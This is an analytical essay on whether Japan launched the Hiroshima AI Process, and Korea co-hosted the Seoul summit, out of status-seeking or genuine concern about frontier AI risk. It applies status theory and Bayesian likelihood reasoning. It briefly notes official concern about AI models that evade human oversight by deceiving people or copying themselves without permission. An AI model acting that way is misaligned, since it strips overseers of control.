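# Status and conviction in AI summit diplomacy: why Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process and Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit

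## The two summits and the claim about why they were held

The Hiroshama AI Process is a Group of Seven (G7) initiative on governing advanced artificial intelligence. Japan launched it in May 2023 while chairing the G7, a group of large industrial democracies. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. That year, Japan and South Korea also each founded a state AI safety institute. Both governments have since given great weight to building national AI industries. This has raised the question of whether they pursued the earlier diplomacy because they feared what the most capable AI models might do, or because leading on a new subject would raise their status among states.

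### Frontier risk and other AI risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops counting once others have overtaken it. In 2023 the usual example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March and which could draft a contract, write a computer program or work through a chemistry problem. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published after hosting the summit that November, uses much the same definition but also includes some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities.

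Frontier risk is severe harm that such models could cause or enable, such as a large cyberattack or a terrorist group getting real help in making a biological weapon. Ministers at Seoul expressed concern about cases like the latter in a statement that the Australian Government reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They also worried about models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

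Summit texts also list other problems under "AI risks". The Bletchley signatories addressed bias, privacy and deceptive content before they turned to the frontier. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists one ministers' session on frontier models and another on energy use, jobs, disinformation and bias. These other problems do not depend on a frontier model, though they may be serious and a government may work hard on them. A cheap image generator is enough to make a deepfake (a realistic fabricated picture, video or recording). Disinformation is a partial exception, because the Bletchley signatories also feared that frontier systems would amplify it. But nearly every government worries about disinformation, so a definition of frontier risk that included it would not help distinguish one government from another.

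The distinction matters because a leader can discuss AI risk at length without mentioning frontier risk. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) named two dangers: a deepening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. Someone counting mentions of risk would score the speech as a sign of concern, though it expressed no worry about weapons or loss of control. Yoon did, however, promise a Korean AI safety institute.

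An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests the safety of AI systems. Britain founded the first in November 2023. Leaders at the Seoul summit described the institutes' work as research, testing and writing guidance. The institutes generally do not license models or punish companies. Kim Myung-joo, the first director of Korea's institute, called it "not a regulatory body" at its opening, according to the press release *AI Safety Institute launched as Korea’s AI Research Hub* (2024). Founding an institute is therefore easier for a government than passing a binding law, so it is weaker evidence of conviction.

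### What happened, May 2023 to November 2024

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, chaired the G7 leaders' annual summit in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023. AI was a small part of it. The communiqué (G7, 2023) opens with a list of sixteen aims, with support for Ukraine first and AI governance last. The leaders discussed AI over a working lunch of about eighty minutes that also covered the world economy and trade, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). They told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and to report by the end of the year. They suggested topics including copyright and disinformation. Korea attended the summit as one of eight invited guests.

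The ministers worked quickly. On 30 October, the G7 (2023) leaders issued a statement on the Hiroshima AI Process, two days before Britain opened its own AI summit. In December, the G7 agreed on the full framework, which includes guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The Government of Japan (2024) calls it the first international framework of its type.

Britain convened and chaired a different sort of summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It had a single purpose, which the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Kishida took part online. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including Japan, Korea, the United States and China, agreed the declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the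 most capable models. This was an unusually blunt official warning, but almost everyone present was willing to sign it, so the signatures of Japan and Korea reveal little about either country.

At Bletchley, the UK government announced in the press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and that France would host the next full in-person meeting.

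Japan's AI safety institute came first, on 14 February 2024. Kishida had announced it in December, and the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) describes itself as the third in the world, after those of Britain and the United States. It sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a computing and software body under Japan's economy ministry (METI). METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives "growing international interests" in AI safety as the reason for founding it. This is an odd reason to give for a safety body, since it refers to other countries' interest and not to any danger, though one sentence from a press office is weak evidence of a motive.

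The Seoul summit followed on 21 and 22 May. On the first day President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-chaired a leaders' session by video link. On the second, Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, led an in-person meeting of ministers in Seoul. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement. Korea's foreign ministry also ran its own AI Global Forum at the same venue that day, so the event was much larger than the "mini virtual summit" it started as.

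The Seoul summit also had a broader agenda, adding "innovation" and "inclusivity" to Bletchley's focus on safety. In *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, a Washington think tank, acknowledge "some merit" in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. They still consider the meeting a success, chiefly because the organisers secured a statement of intent for the new safety institutes to work together as a network.

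Korea opened its own institute on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The science ministry described it as a follow-up to the May summit (Korea Times, 2024). The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, and its remit includes possible loss of control over AI, which is a frontier risk.

### A turn in the chair and an offer to co-host

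Japan and Korea came to their summit roles in different ways. The G7 chair rotates each year and 2023 was Japan's turn, so Japan would have hosted a summit that spring even without the rise of generative AI. The chairmanship itself is therefore no evidence of motive. How Japan used the position does need explaining, because the G7 created a standing process on generative AI, named it after the host city, and continued the work after the summit.

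Korea could have declined to co-host, since the summit series, which Britain had begun, had no fixed rotation of hosts. Its government sounded pleased with the role. In the British press release, a Korean spokesperson described the minister as "delighted" and Korea as "a world leader in technologies like AI". The following spring, in *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), a UK government announcement, Lee Jong-ho spoke of taking "the baton from the UK". These statements don't show who approached whom. The phrase "agreed to co-host" is equally consistent with a Korean bid and a British request that Seoul accepted.

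None of the leaders who took these decisions is still in office. In Japan, Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Kishida in October 2024 and Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba a year later, but all three come from the Liberal Democratic Party. The break in Korea was much sharper. Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, six days after the safety institute opened. Parliament impeached him, the Constitutional Court confirmed his removal in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidential election that June. This complicates any argument from later conduct, because Lee's spending on AI is weak evidence of what Yoon believed in May 2024. But a policy that outlives a change of party looks more like a settled national priority than one president's enthusiasm.

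### The thesis

The sceptical reading of these events has no canonical author. Its parts turn up separately, in remarks about Korea's taste for hosting, about Japan's wish to write rules, or about the industrial policies of either country. Put together as a single argument, it runs:

1. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process mainly to gain standing in the making of AI rules.
2. Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit mainly to gain standing of the same kind.
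3. Neither government held much frontier-risk conviction, meaning a belief that frontier risk is serious, held firmly enough that the government accepts costs to reduce it.
4. In both countries the promotion of AI was already the domestic priority.

Therefore the later emphasis on promotion is continuity, and neither government has retreated from an earlier commitment to safety.

There is little doubt about the later emphasis, but whether it marks a change is disputed. In November 2026 President Lee asked parliament for 21.3 trillion won for AI and three industrial "megaprojects", including semiconductors, nearly twice the current year's amount, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment in record budget* (2026). The same month, the Jiji Press agency reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) that Tokyo would state that aim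 in its revised national security documents.

The conclusion rests almost entirely on premises 3 and 4. If neither government ever had much conviction, and both were already promoting AI, then by promoting it today they are continuing what they were doing before, whatever their reasons for hosting. The premises about standing explain why governments without much fear of frontier AI would have held summits about it. They support premise 3 less strongly than they may seem to, because a government can want credit for leading on a danger it sincerely believes in, and politicians often do. Even strong evidence that Kishida or Yoon wanted standing would leave open whether they were also worried.

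The premise about domestic priorities looks the easiest of the four to support, at least for Korea. On 4 April 2024, some seven weeks before the Seoul summit, the science ministry announced a top-level council of officials and companies to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, as the government portal smartcity.go.kr (2024) reported. In September the government set 2027 as the deadline for this goal, in the same policy statement in which it promised a safety institute by the end of November, according to MLex's *South Korea to set up AI safety institute by November* (2024). Korea was therefore already seeking to promote AI before the summit, and it presented the safety institute as one item in a programme for national advancement. That does not show that the institute was for display, since countries that mean to build a great deal of AI have their own reasons to want it safe.

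Premise 3 is much harder to establish because it claims that something was absent. One would expect a voluntary code and an institute without regulatory powers from a government that did not take frontier risk very seriously, but also from one that did and had few developers of frontier models within reach of its laws. The thesis can also hold for one country and fail for the other.

### The rival and the mixed view

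On the strongest rival reading, both governments put promotion first now but did not always do so. On this account, officials in Tokyo and Seoul were truly alarmed in 2023 and 2024, when the leap in AI's abilities was new, and the alarm weakened as competition grew and governments changed. Several of the events above fit this reading. Japan had a safety institute running less than four months after Bletchley. Korea included loss of control in its institute's remit, and ministers from both countries signed the passage at Seoul on weapons and on models that evade oversight. But defenders of this reading must show, with evidence beyond signed statements and newly opened institutes, that commitment actually reached a higher level in those years and then fell.

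On the mixed view, concern and ambition coexisted throughout. Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, came close to saying so in the Government of Japan's account of the Hiroshima process. Matsuo described Japan as generally positive about developing and using AI but also active on safety, which put it in a "middle ground" between promoters and regulators, and added that it would be important to show Japan's leadership. Matsuo mentioned safety, industry and standing within two or three sentences, with no sign of seeing any conflict between them. Officials were unlikely to admit indifference to safety in a government publication, but the open reference to leadership suggests that they were not embarrassed to want it.

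Writers friendly to Korea describe its role in similar terms. *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) calls the country "an important facilitator" of international discussion on AI. Ramage works for the Korea Economic Institute of America, which represents a Korean public research body under US foreign-agent law. Like most published comment on the summit, the phrase describes Korea's role without explaining its motive.

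Japan's recent conduct is hard to explain by a single motive. On 9 November 2026 Prime Minister Takaichi told a French-hosted meeting that cutting-edge AI was creating new security problems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Jiji's report, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), adds that she explained Japan's aim of hosting an AI summit at an early date. Sixteen days later the ruling party gave broad approval to the outline for making Japan the leading AI nation after the United States and China. Within a month, the same government had expressed concern about frontier risk, a wish to host a summit and an industrial ambition. A defender of the thesis can reply that this is evidence about 2026, after three more years of AI progress, and that Kishida's government may not have shared this concern about AI risk in 2023.

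## Status, rule-making interest and conviction as motives for hosting

Scholars of international relations use the term "status" for a country's standing, and they disagree about some of its basic features. The term needs a definition before it can explain much about why Japan and Korea acted, because almost anything a government does abroad could be described as seeking status.

### What status is

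In *Status in World Politics*, Paul, Larson and Wohlforth define status as "collective beliefs about a given state's ranking on valued attributes", which include wealth, military force, culture and diplomatic clout. By this definition, getting richer or writing a good AI policy raises a government's status only if other governments notice and voluntarily defer to it. France received a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council after the Second World War because the existing great powers treated it as one of them, regardless of its material strength.

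Status can mean membership in a club, such as the G7, or rank within it. A new member need not push anyone out, though members usually keep a club small so that belonging still means something. Rank is scarcer, since only one state can be first. MacDonald and Parent argue in *The Status of Status in World Politics* that the usual definition of status conceals contradictions between membership and standing. Japan has belonged to the G7 from the start, so it could gain only rank among its peers. Korea came to Hiroshima as a guest, so recognition as a regular participant would itself have been a gain.

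The political scientist Marina Duque argues in *Recognizing International Status* (2018) that status depends on membership in a club, which a state gains by following the club's rules, and does not simply reflect wealth or arms. Duque's later book measures recognition by the network of embassies between states. According to a review by Krzysztof Krakowski, it finds that bids for status that require large sacrifices, such as building nuclear weapons or adopting human-rights conventions, rarely work. If so, hosting AI summits may have brought Japan and Korea very little status. But leaders can seek status without gaining it, so whether either country's standing rose afterwards is poor evidence of why its leaders acted.

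Paul and colleagues also list "status markers", the positions and ceremonies through which states show one another respect. These include summit meetings, membership of elite clubs and leadership posts in international organisations. This complicates the sceptical reading of the two summits. If hosting is a marker of status, every host gains some, including one that hosts out of fear or as a favour, so the gain doesn't prove that the host was seeking status.

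### Mobility, competition and creativity

The best-known account of how states pursue status comes from Larson and Shevchenko (2010), in *Status Seekers*, who took it from social identity theory, a psychological theory about people's wish to belong to groups they can think well of. It describes three strategies:

- **Mobility:** copying the values and institutions of higher-ranked states in order to join them.
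- **Competition:** trying to equal or beat a higher-ranked state at the thing its rank depends on.
- **Creativity:** persuading others to value something different, at which one's own state does well.

Mobility, competition and creativity all have plausible counterparts in AI policy. Founding a safety institute soon after Britain and the United States looks like mobility. Korea's goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers is almost purely competitive. A country without the best models that urges the world to admire good AI rules is being creative. None of these labels proves a motive, since a government might found an institute simply because it wants models tested. But they do show that a wish for rank could produce both "safety diplomacy" and "AI promotion", which contrasting the two tends to hide. Officials who wanted Korea to be third in AI and officials who wanted it to host AI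 summits may both have been seeking rank.

Larson and Shevchenko developed the theory by studying China and Russia. In a policy brief, *Prestige Matters*, they argue that both countries contribute more to global governance when they expect prestige from it. China sponsored six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. After the attacks of September 2001, Russia shared intelligence with the United States and opened its airspace to American planes. Both contributions were substantial, but Russia's did not last, and Larson and Shevchenko put much of the blame on Washington's unwillingness to treat Moscow as a partner. The invasion of Iraq and the revolutions in neighbouring states also gave Russia reasons to turn away, so the case does not isolate the effect of status. It still suggests that work done for recognition should shrink when the recognition stops.

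### Good powers, hosts and niches

Most research on status concerns great powers and the wars they fight over rank. Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues (2017), in *Moral authority and status in International Relations*, looked at smaller states, whose usual problem is being overlooked. One remedy is to do something useful or moral for international order and have a great power praise it in public.

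The main case is Norway, which has specialised in mediating foreign conflicts since the 1990s. The work cost little and brought recognition quickly. Jan Petersen, a Conservative who had been an outspoken critic of the policy, became foreign minister in 2001 and found that his British and American counterparts wanted to hear about Norway's mediation in Sri Lanka. He soon came to support the policy, telling a seminar in 2002, "We need a few products like that." In 2011 President Obama said that Norway "punches above its weight", though he also said this of Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and the Philippines.

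Hosting is another way of getting noticed. Scott Snyder, a Korea specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, coined the term "hosting diplomacy" for Korea's practice of organising major conferences to raise its profile. In *Middle-Power Korea*, he credited the meetings that Korea convened between 2010 and 2012 with earning it "a seat at the table". CSIS's *The Korean Pivot* argues that hosting puts a country at the centre of a network, where it can connect governments that would otherwise deal with each other less. It describes Korea as well suited to this role because Korean initiatives do not alarm neighbouring countries.

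The term "hosting diplomacy" describes a practice but doesn't explain why a country adopts it. In *Challenges and Benefits of South Korea's Middle Power Aspirations*, Snyder writes that Korea sought to contribute partly to repay decades of international support, a motive of obligation rather than status. Calling the AI summit hosting diplomacy therefore doesn't show that Korea co-hosted it for status.

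Snyder also doubted that the practice would last, and thought that Korea had yet to make one international issue its own. Scholars use the term niche diplomacy when a state with limited means concentrates on a single subject until others associate the subject with it. Wohlforth and colleagues mention the Netherlands for international law, Switzerland for acting as a go-between, and Canada for peacekeeping.

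AI safety was an attractive niche in 2023 because it was new and important, and few governments had a reputation in it. Building such a reputation takes longer than hosting a summit, where the host's work is mostly over when the delegates go home. A government that wants to be known for AI safety in twenty years has to employ people who are good at it. Niche diplomacy undertaken purely for prestige could therefore produce years of sincere and competent safety work, which makes it hard to infer motives from results.

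### Whether "middle power" fits Japan

A middle power is a state below the great powers that seeks influence through coalitions, institutions and specialised issues. Korea fits this definition, and its governments have called it a middle power. The Asan Forum's *South Korea’s Middle Power Multilateral Diplomacy* describes Seoul's active use of the label, including in MIKTA, its group with Mexico, Indonesia, Turkey and Australia. The main objection to the term is that it is too modest. CSIS preferred to call Korea a "global" power because it could have worldwide influence in particular niches.

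Japan is harder to classify as a middle power. It belongs to the G7, and it has historically claimed a higher status. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* examines why the United States refused to recognise Japan as an equal in the decades before the Second World War, a dispute that no middle power would have had. But G7 membership does not rule out being a middle power, because Canada is a member and is the textbook example of one. Quillette (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, both leaders of G7 countries, have proposed a coalition of lesser democratic powers. The political scientist Yoshihide Soeya called Japan itself a middle power in the title of a 2005 book.

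Much of the disagreement comes from how "middle power" is defined. Wohlforth and colleagues note that scholars have defined middle powers by their material position, their behaviour, their effect on international affairs, and what they and others call them. Japan's economy is too large to fit the first definition comfortably, but its support for multilateral institutions fits the second very well. Wohlforth and colleagues add that the criteria for counting as a middle power are loose, and that academic writing about middle powers often helps to promote the states it describes.

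In 2023 the developers of the most capable AI models were American, and neither Japan nor Korea had a company at that level. Both therefore had to seek influence over AI without owning the technology. This put them in the position of middle powers in AI, even if Japan is not one in general. The sceptical reading does not depend on whether Japan is a middle power, because great powers want status too.

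### Four other motives for the same summit

A government might launch an international process on AI for at least four reasons besides status. These motives are easiest to tell apart by who has to notice the process for the government to get what it wants.

Hosting brings a government status only if other governments notice. Rule-making interest, the material gain a state expects from rules that suit its firms and laws, doesn't depend on recognition. For example, a country that regulates AI lightly and whose companies sell abroad gains from a light international standard, whoever drafted it. The two motives get confused because both make officials eager to lead. But an official moved by rule-making interest would let another country take the credit for a favourable text, while one moved by status might accept a worse text if it were named after a city in their own country.

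A government that does an ally a favour needs that ally to notice. Wohlforth and colleagues quote an unusually frank example from Knut Vollebæk, Norway's foreign minister in the late 1990s. Vollebæk had no great wish to get involved in Haiti, but Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, asked for help, and refusing seemed unwise. In return he gained access, which he could use to "speak about salmon and other things". Korea would have had the same kind of motive if it had agreed to co-host because London asked or because Washington would approve.

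A summit puts a leader on the evening news next to foreign leaders. If voters notice, this domestic publicity helps the leader whatever foreigners think. Norway's peace work may have mattered even more to Norwegians' self-image than to Norway's reputation abroad.

A government motivated by conviction about frontier risk wants to stop a weapon from being built or a model from escaping control. It may seek publicity to persuade others to act, but it would keep working without publicity.

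Real cases are less clear-cut than these definitions. In the same remarks, Vollebæk called Norway's involvement both an expression of a moral attitude and a matter of *Realpolitik*. There is no reason to think the minister was lying about either. A government may even seek prestige through a particular subject because it believes in that subject. Such a government is motivated by both status and conviction, provided it would still make sacrifices for the subject without the prestige.

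A government that believes frontier AI is dangerous but will not make sacrifices to reduce the danger lacks frontier-risk conviction as the thesis defines it, even if its ministers are privately worried. A definition that counted private worry would be almost impossible to test. However, a country with no frontier developer cannot show conviction by restraining one, so a fair test looks only at sacrifices its government could have chosen to make, such as paying for testing staff, imposing duties on domestic firms or irritating an ally.

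Motives also change. According to Wohlforth and colleagues, Norway may not have begun its policy of involvement for status. Ministers noticed the status benefits later, and these became a reason to continue. Similarly, a Japanese or Korean official who spoke in 2025 about the value of leadership could be describing a motive that developed after the summit.

### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence can help to tell these motives apart. The table gives what each motive, acting alone, would lead one to expect.

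| Evidence | Status | Rule-making interest | Service to an ally | Domestic publicity | Frontier-risk conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers officials name | Whatever the foreign audience is discussing | Conflicting laws, copyright, barriers to data | Those on the ally's list | Those voters already know, such as deepfakes | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in detail and unprompted |
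| What they tell people at home | The world looks to us | Our firms will gain | The alliance is strong | The leader is a statesman | The danger is real and precautions will cost money |
| Costs they accept | Visible ones | Negotiating effort, but few burdens on domestic firms | What the ally asks for | Small ones, well timed | Also those that nobody sees |
| Conduct once attention moves on | They find a newer subject | They persist until the rules are settled | They follow the ally | They stop | They continue, and do more as models improve |
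| Choice when standing and safety conflict | Standing | Whichever suits domestic firms | The ally's preference | Whichever is popular | Safety |

The dangers officials name are the easiest evidence of conviction to collect but also the weakest, especially when they appear in a joint declaration. Speeches and agendas that a government wrote itself are better evidence, particularly when nobody was pressing it to mention frontier risk.

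Domestic speeches are harder to tailor to foreigners, but they do not distinguish every pair of motives. Wohlforth and colleagues hold that small states deeply involved in world politics cannot separate seeking status from seeking legitimacy at home, because leaders bring foreign praise back to voters. This overlap does little to weaken the claim that Japan and Korea lacked conviction. Boasting at home about foreign praise is compatible with seeking status or publicity, and neither requires fear of frontier AI. A minister who tells taxpayers that a danger they have never heard of will cost them money is harder to explain without conviction.

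Heavy spending does not prove conviction, because states also spend to impress. Paul and colleagues suggest that China may be building aircraft carriers precisely because they are so expensive. Whether outsiders can see the spending matters more than its size. Paul and colleagues argue that status-seekers favour things others can observe and neglect less visible goods, much as a person trying to impress the neighbours buys a car rather than more insurance. Their example is India, which was competing to put a man on the moon while rural clinics often lacked clean syringes. In AI policy, the launch of an institute is much more visible than its staffing three years later or an exercise in which ministries rehearse their response to an AI-assisted cyberattack.

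A host government's conduct after the summit is better evidence of conviction than almost anything else it does. But public bodies are hard to close, and an AI safety institute can survive long after anyone in government cares about it, so its existence years later is weak evidence. Growth in its budget or powers would be stronger evidence, as would the government's refusal to let it become an agency for promoting the industry.

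A direct conflict between standing and safety would be the best evidence of a government's motives, but such conflicts are rare and governments avoid them where they can. Norway has made choices in both directions. It objected to NATO membership for Franco's Spain on principle, which Wohlforth and colleagues attribute more to altruism than to status. Decades later it joined in bombing Libya, which ran counter to its humanitarian tradition and pleased Washington, although the UN mandate was phrased in humanitarian terms. In AI, such a conflict would arise if a national safety institute found a dangerous capability, a week before launch, in the model on which its government's claim to a top-three rank depended. The government's decision on whether to delay the launch would be stronger evidence of its motives than its communiqués.

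### How far the evidence should move the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it clear why some of these observations matter more than others. In its simplest form:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to one, the evidence is about as likely either way and should barely change one's mind.

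Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a government is equally likely to have hosted mainly for status, without much conviction, or mainly from conviction. The prime minister then gives a speech about the country's leadership in AI governance. A status-seeking government would almost certainly give this speech, with a probability of 95%. A sincere government would very probably give it too, because hosts do, with a probability of 80%. The speech is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, times as likely if the motive was status, which raises the probability of that motive from 50% to 54%.

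Next, suppose that two years later the government is still paying for unpublicised tests of whether AI models can help make weapons. If the probability of this is 10% under A and 40% under B, the ratio is 0.25 and the probability of A falls from 54% to about 23%, a much larger change than the speech produced.

If an investigator looks for such testing and finds none, the ratio is 90% ÷ 60%, or 1.5 in favour of status, and the probability of A rises from 54% to only 64%. Finding it would multiply the odds by four in favour of conviction. Its absence is weaker evidence because the estimates assume that even sincere governments often fail to do such testing, which seems realistic. The sceptical reading relies heavily on things Japan and Korea did not do, so it needs many such absences to make a strong case.

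Ten speeches about leadership that the same office wrote from the same talking points provide little more evidence for A than the first one alone. Treating them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would wrongly raise the probability of A from 50% to 85%.

Comparing only two hypotheses also leaves out the possibility that a government both wanted status and had conviction. Suppose this mixed hypothesis and the other two each start at one third, and that under the mixed hypothesis the probability of the speech is 95% and that of the quiet testing is 35%. After both observations, status without conviction stands at about 13%, conviction at 43% and the mixture at 44%. Evidence of costly action can thus greatly weaken the claim that a government had no conviction while leaving it quite unclear whether the government also wanted prestige.

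### The objection that states have no single motive

Some scholars would reject the attempt to assign motives to a state. Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, criticises the dominant work on status for scaling up findings about individual psychology and so treating states as unitary actors or even as persons. By this reasoning, the motives in May 2023 belonged not to Japan but to Kishida, diplomats, industry officials and the politicians who advised them, who need not have wanted the same thing. Such a coalition may have no single motive. A foreign ministry might support a summit for prestige, an economy ministry for favourable rules, and a few technical advisers because GPT-4 has frightened them.

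Defenders of the thesis can reply that they need only claim which motive was decisive. A motive was decisive if the government would not have acted as it did without it. Korea's act was agreeing to co-host, and Japan's was using the G7 chair to create a standing process on AI. If Seoul would have agreed without any fear of frontier risk, but would have declined without the prestige, then status was decisive and conviction was not, even if many sincere people worked on the summit.

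This is a fair reply, and historians and courts regularly reason this way, but it makes the thesis harder to establish. If prestige and conviction were each enough alone, removing either would have changed nothing, so neither was decisive. If the government needed both, then both were decisive and the word "mainly" has no clear meaning. The thesis is right only where prestige was needed and conviction was not, and showing this requires knowing something about what a government would have done in circumstances that never arose.

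This difficulty affects the claim about continuity less, because researchers can investigate how much conviction the governments had without ranking every reason for holding a summit. They can apply Ward's point by identifying the people who could have rejected the summit, or the spending that followed, and finding out what those people wanted.

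## Japan's reasons for launching the Hiroshima AI Process

Japan has chaired the G7 or the larger Group of Twenty (G20) three times since 2016, and each time its government proposed AI principles to the other members. The first proposal came more than six years before ChatGPT, so alarm at frontier models cannot explain how the practice began. That alarm could still have given Japan a new reason to continue in 2023. If it did, signs of it should appear in the G7 leaders' mandate, in the code of conduct that followed, or in what Kishida and his officials said the process was for.

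### The precedents of 2016 and 2019

In April 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and now prime minister, hosted G7 ministers in Takamatsu for their first meeting on information technology in 21 years. The Japan Times (2016) reported that she presented eight principles for AI developers and found general support for discussing them further. The principles were transparency, help for users, human control, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The ministry modelled its Japanese text on the privacy and security guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that writes many common standards.

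The principle of human control matters most here, because losing that control is a frontier risk. Takaichi also repeated to reporters the prediction that AI would some day match human intelligence, according to *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), a transcript from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry). But Takaichi drew a hopeful conclusion, that the G7 should make sure AI contributed to human prosperity and "should lead the effort" to write principles together with international organisations.

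For Japanese readers, the emphasis shifted from the G7 to Japan. In *平成29年総務大臣年頭所感*, a New Year's message in a Japanese telecommunications journal, Takaichi (2017) recalled proposing the principles and promised to play the central role in speeding up the international debate. In the passage on AI, she also promised more research on AI and more use of it, and mentioned no dangers.

In July 2017 an expert panel at the ministry turned the principles into draft guidelines for discussion in the G7 and the OECD. The panel argued that Japan, as an ageing country, would need a lot of AI and could contribute greatly to international society by sharing what it learned about developing AI carefully. It rejected regulation as an aim because the technology was still developing. That October the ministry and the OECD held a joint conference on AI in Paris, which Tsuchiya (2018) listed among Japan's efforts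 in a presentation to a United Nations forum.

Japanese officials trace this history back to Takamatsu. Iida (2024), in *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*, follows it from the 2016 proposal through G7 meetings in Italy and Canada to the AI principles that the OECD adopted in May 2019. The G20, chaired by Japan, adopted its own version a month later. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, agrees that the OECD's principles reflected Takaichi's. Takaichi's principles probably had some influence, but it is hard to measure because many others were writing principles too. A May 2018 survey by Japan's Cabinet Office lists work by the White House, the European Commission, the engineers' association IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

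Human control, the principle in the 2016 proposal closest to frontier risk, fared worse than the others. In March 2019 the Japanese government agreed on a set of "human-centric" principles and proposed them to the G20, according to *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a review for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC. Yoshinaga lists their seven headings, which include education, privacy, fair competition and innovation but not control, and suggests that control may now be worth reviving. The ministry had not kept control among the headings by the time Japan next chaired a major summit, so it was probably not the ministry's top priority.

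At the Osaka G20 in June 2019, Japan also promoted "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders with few barriers as long as governments protect privacy and security. Kishida later told the OECD that this idea "forms the foundation" of Japan's efforts towards trustworthy AI, according to the Government of Japan's *Co-creation of the Flow of Change* (2024). An idea about data transfers is a more natural foundation for common rules for digital business than for a campaign against AI-assisted weapons.

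Yoichi Iida of the communications ministry chaired the G7 working group in 2016, the G20's digital task force in 2019 and the working group on the Hiroshima process in 2023, according to a speaker's profile from the conference Asia Tech x Singapore. Japan also used much the same method each time, proposing principles as chair, keeping them voluntary and bringing in the OECD. This looks like an established way of working, which officials would probably have used again in 2023 whatever they thought of GPT-4.

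### From the mandate to the code of conduct

The idea of a G7 forum on generative AI came from the digital ministers. They agreed to set one up when they met in Takasaki on 30 April 2023, six weeks after GPT-4 appeared, according to a communications ministry summary. Its five topics were governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and the responsible use of generative AI. Three weeks later, the leaders in Hiroshima adopted the same topics when they ordered the process. CSIS's *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024) credits the working group that Iida led with driving the launch. Kishida has said "I proposed" it. Both accounts can be true, because a leader had to take up the ministers' forum for it to become a leaders' process.

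None of the five topics is a frontier risk. The leaders wrote only that discussions "could include" these topics, so a government worried about biological weapons could have raised that risk later. But at the height of public excitement about GPT-4, the leaders chose to mention copyright rather than any frontier risk.

The Japanese government's own list of risks was similar. On 9 May Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council, an advisory body of experts and officials. Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023) cited worries about privacy, copyright and misinformation as the background. The council published a first summary of the issues on 26 May, five days after the summit. A later presentation by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reproduces the summary's seven risks: leaks of confidential or personal data, easier crime, disinformation, more sophisticated cyberattacks,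 the use of AI in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment. Of these, only the cyberattack risk is close to a frontier risk. Ogura, another ministry speaker, reproduced a heading from the same summary on taking the lead in building international rules.

On 30 October, the G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles, which are little more than headings, and a longer code of conduct that explains what developers should do about each. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* deals with frontier risk in at least three places. Under the code, developers should test their systems, especially before release, for a list of dangers that begins with weapons. They should share information about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards. They should also protect a model's weights, the numbers it has learned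 in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

Much of this wording came from the voluntary commitments that several American companies made to the US government in July 2023, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Both texts add that a model's cyber abilities "could also have useful defensive applications", and both say companies should guard against insiders as they would to protect their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". They also list the dangers to test for in the same order.

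| Danger to test for | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological and radiological | Adds nuclear weapons and help to non-state actors |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Almost the same words |
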